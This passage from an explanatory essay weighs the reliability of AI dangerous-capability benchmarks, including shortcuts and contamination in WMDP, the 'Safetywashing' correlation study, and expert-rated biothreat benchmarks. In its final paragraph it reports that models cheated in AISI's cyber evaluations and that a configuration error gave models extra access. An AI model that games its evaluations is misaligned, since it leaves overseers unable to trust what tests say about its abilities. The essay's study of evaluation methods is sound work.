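The researchers removed those 405 questions, leaving 868 that they consider a better test of knowledge. One of their small models scored 53% on the full set and 43% on the reduced set. They may have removed too many, since a model that knows some biology can sometimes recognise the only true statement among the four answers without seeing the question.

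WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have the same weakness. One asks what a setting called "max_len" does, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of something. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives this example from a sample of 28 questions, which is too small to show how common the problem is.

These shortcuts can't explain why the strongest models score around 90%. They matter more for a model that scores 50%, which may know almost nothing about the subject.

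Contamination is harder to detect. WMDP's questions have been public since March 2024, so newer models may have been trained on the answers, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check. But contamination probably doesn't explain the models' scores without the questions. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three models, and its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

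Shortcuts and contamination raise scores, so they are reasons to discount a high score but not to doubt a low one. Refusals and weak elicitation lower scores, which makes a low score less reassuring and gives no reason to discount a high one. If a developer reports a single percentage without describing the test conditions, readers can't tell which kind of error is larger.

### Whether safety tests measure general ability

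Even a well-written safety benchmark may measure little more than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written for the Center for AI Safety, examines this possibility. The term means presenting ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This single combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

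Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and none are tied

A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of five models, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

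Ren and colleagues arranged every score so that higher meant safer. A model that answered more WMDP questions correctly therefore counted as less safe.

| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
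| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Machiavelli | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Fewer correct answers | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Fewer correct answers | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biology | Fewer correct answers | −87.5% |

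"Safetywashing" concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly track general ability. A company could improve its score on one of these by training a larger model, then call the result safety progress. WMDP can't be misused this way, because a more capable model looks less safe on it.

WMDP scores correlate so strongly with general ability that a high score adds little to what readers could have guessed from the model's mathematics and reading scores. A high score may still be a sign of danger, since general ability probably helps make a model useful to an attacker. The correlation also gives some support to Ho and Berg's view of low scores, because a model that does badly on WMDP is usually weak at most things, unless someone has deliberately removed the knowledge.

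I wouldn't apply the exact figures to current models. The study's models all date from 2024 or earlier and range from half a billion parameters to more than 50 billion. High correlations are easy to get across such a wide range. Among today's leading models, which are much closer together, WMDP scores could depend more on how each developer filtered its training data.

### Starting from the steps of an attack

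Some newer benchmarks try to measure danger more directly by starting with what an attacker would have to do. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of one of these, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They object that earlier benchmarks miss the non-biological parts of an attack and the connections between its steps, and that most tests check only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is better than what a person could find without AI.

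Their benchmark has 1,010 prompts in nine categories, which cover every stage of an attack, including choosing a target, acquiring and producing the bacteria, and keeping the plan secret. The team kept prompts that a person couldn't easily answer with an ordinary web search, so a good answer suggests the model provides real help.

There is no answer key. In the pilot, 15 experts in microbiology, biosecurity and covert operations rated an unnamed open model's answers for accuracy, completeness and the hazard they would pose if published, among other things. The table gives the share of answers that reached each of two thresholds on a ten-point scale.

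| Rating | At least 6 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Most of the answers were accurate, but few were also complete and hazardous. A multiple-choice test would have given a result close to the first row and made the model look far more dangerous. Ackerman and colleagues gave the model an overall B+ at the stricter standard and judged the risk fairly low.

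That conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion and on thresholds the benchmark's builders chose. Nobody tried to put the answers into practice, and the benchmark covers only bacteria. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a rival approach, criticizes the benchmark for treating tasks separately and for having no scale for how far a conversation has escalated towards harm.

Success at separate steps doesn't show that someone could complete the whole attack. If an attack had nine independent steps and a person using AI had an 80% chance of success at each, they would have about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) of completing all nine on the first try. Repeated attempts would raise that chance. *ABC-Bench* therefore recommends matching tasks to individual steps so that testers can estimate the chance of completing the whole attack.

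*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) derives biological design tasks from policy documents, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the EU AI Act. It includes only tasks for which a database already held laboratory measurements, so its builders can check a model's design against real data without making anything. This avoids relying on expert opinion, but it favours dangers that scientists have already measured over those an attacker would be most likely to pursue.

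### Faults that outsiders can find

The criticisms of WMDP partly count in its favour. Outsiders could find the shortcuts because they could read the questions, and anyone can now use the 868 questions that remain. Ho and Berg argue that public benchmarks are the only biology tests whose published results readers can clearly interpret, because readers can look at sample questions.

In their published results for the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues report that 47.6% of answers reached the lower threshold either for hazard or for both accuracy and completeness. Yet their figures for the nine categories on this measure are all above 75%, which is impossible if the overall figure is right. The rest of their data supports the overall figure, and a reader can work out from the paper alone that the category figures seem to leave out completeness.

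People can keep using a test after someone finds a fault in it. *BioVeil MATRIX* still used WMDP for its comparisons in 2026 because it was the most standard option. xAI reported WMDP scores for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, a year after *Deep Ignorance* described the shortcuts. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath was more effective because Epoch controls the official version and retested models on it.

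Private testers sometimes disclose their own mistakes too. AISI reported the configuration error that gave models extra access in its Zero Energy test, as well as cheating by models in its cyber evaluations. But outsiders could not have found either problem without AISI's help, and they cannot know how many similar faults other private testers have missed or not disclosed.
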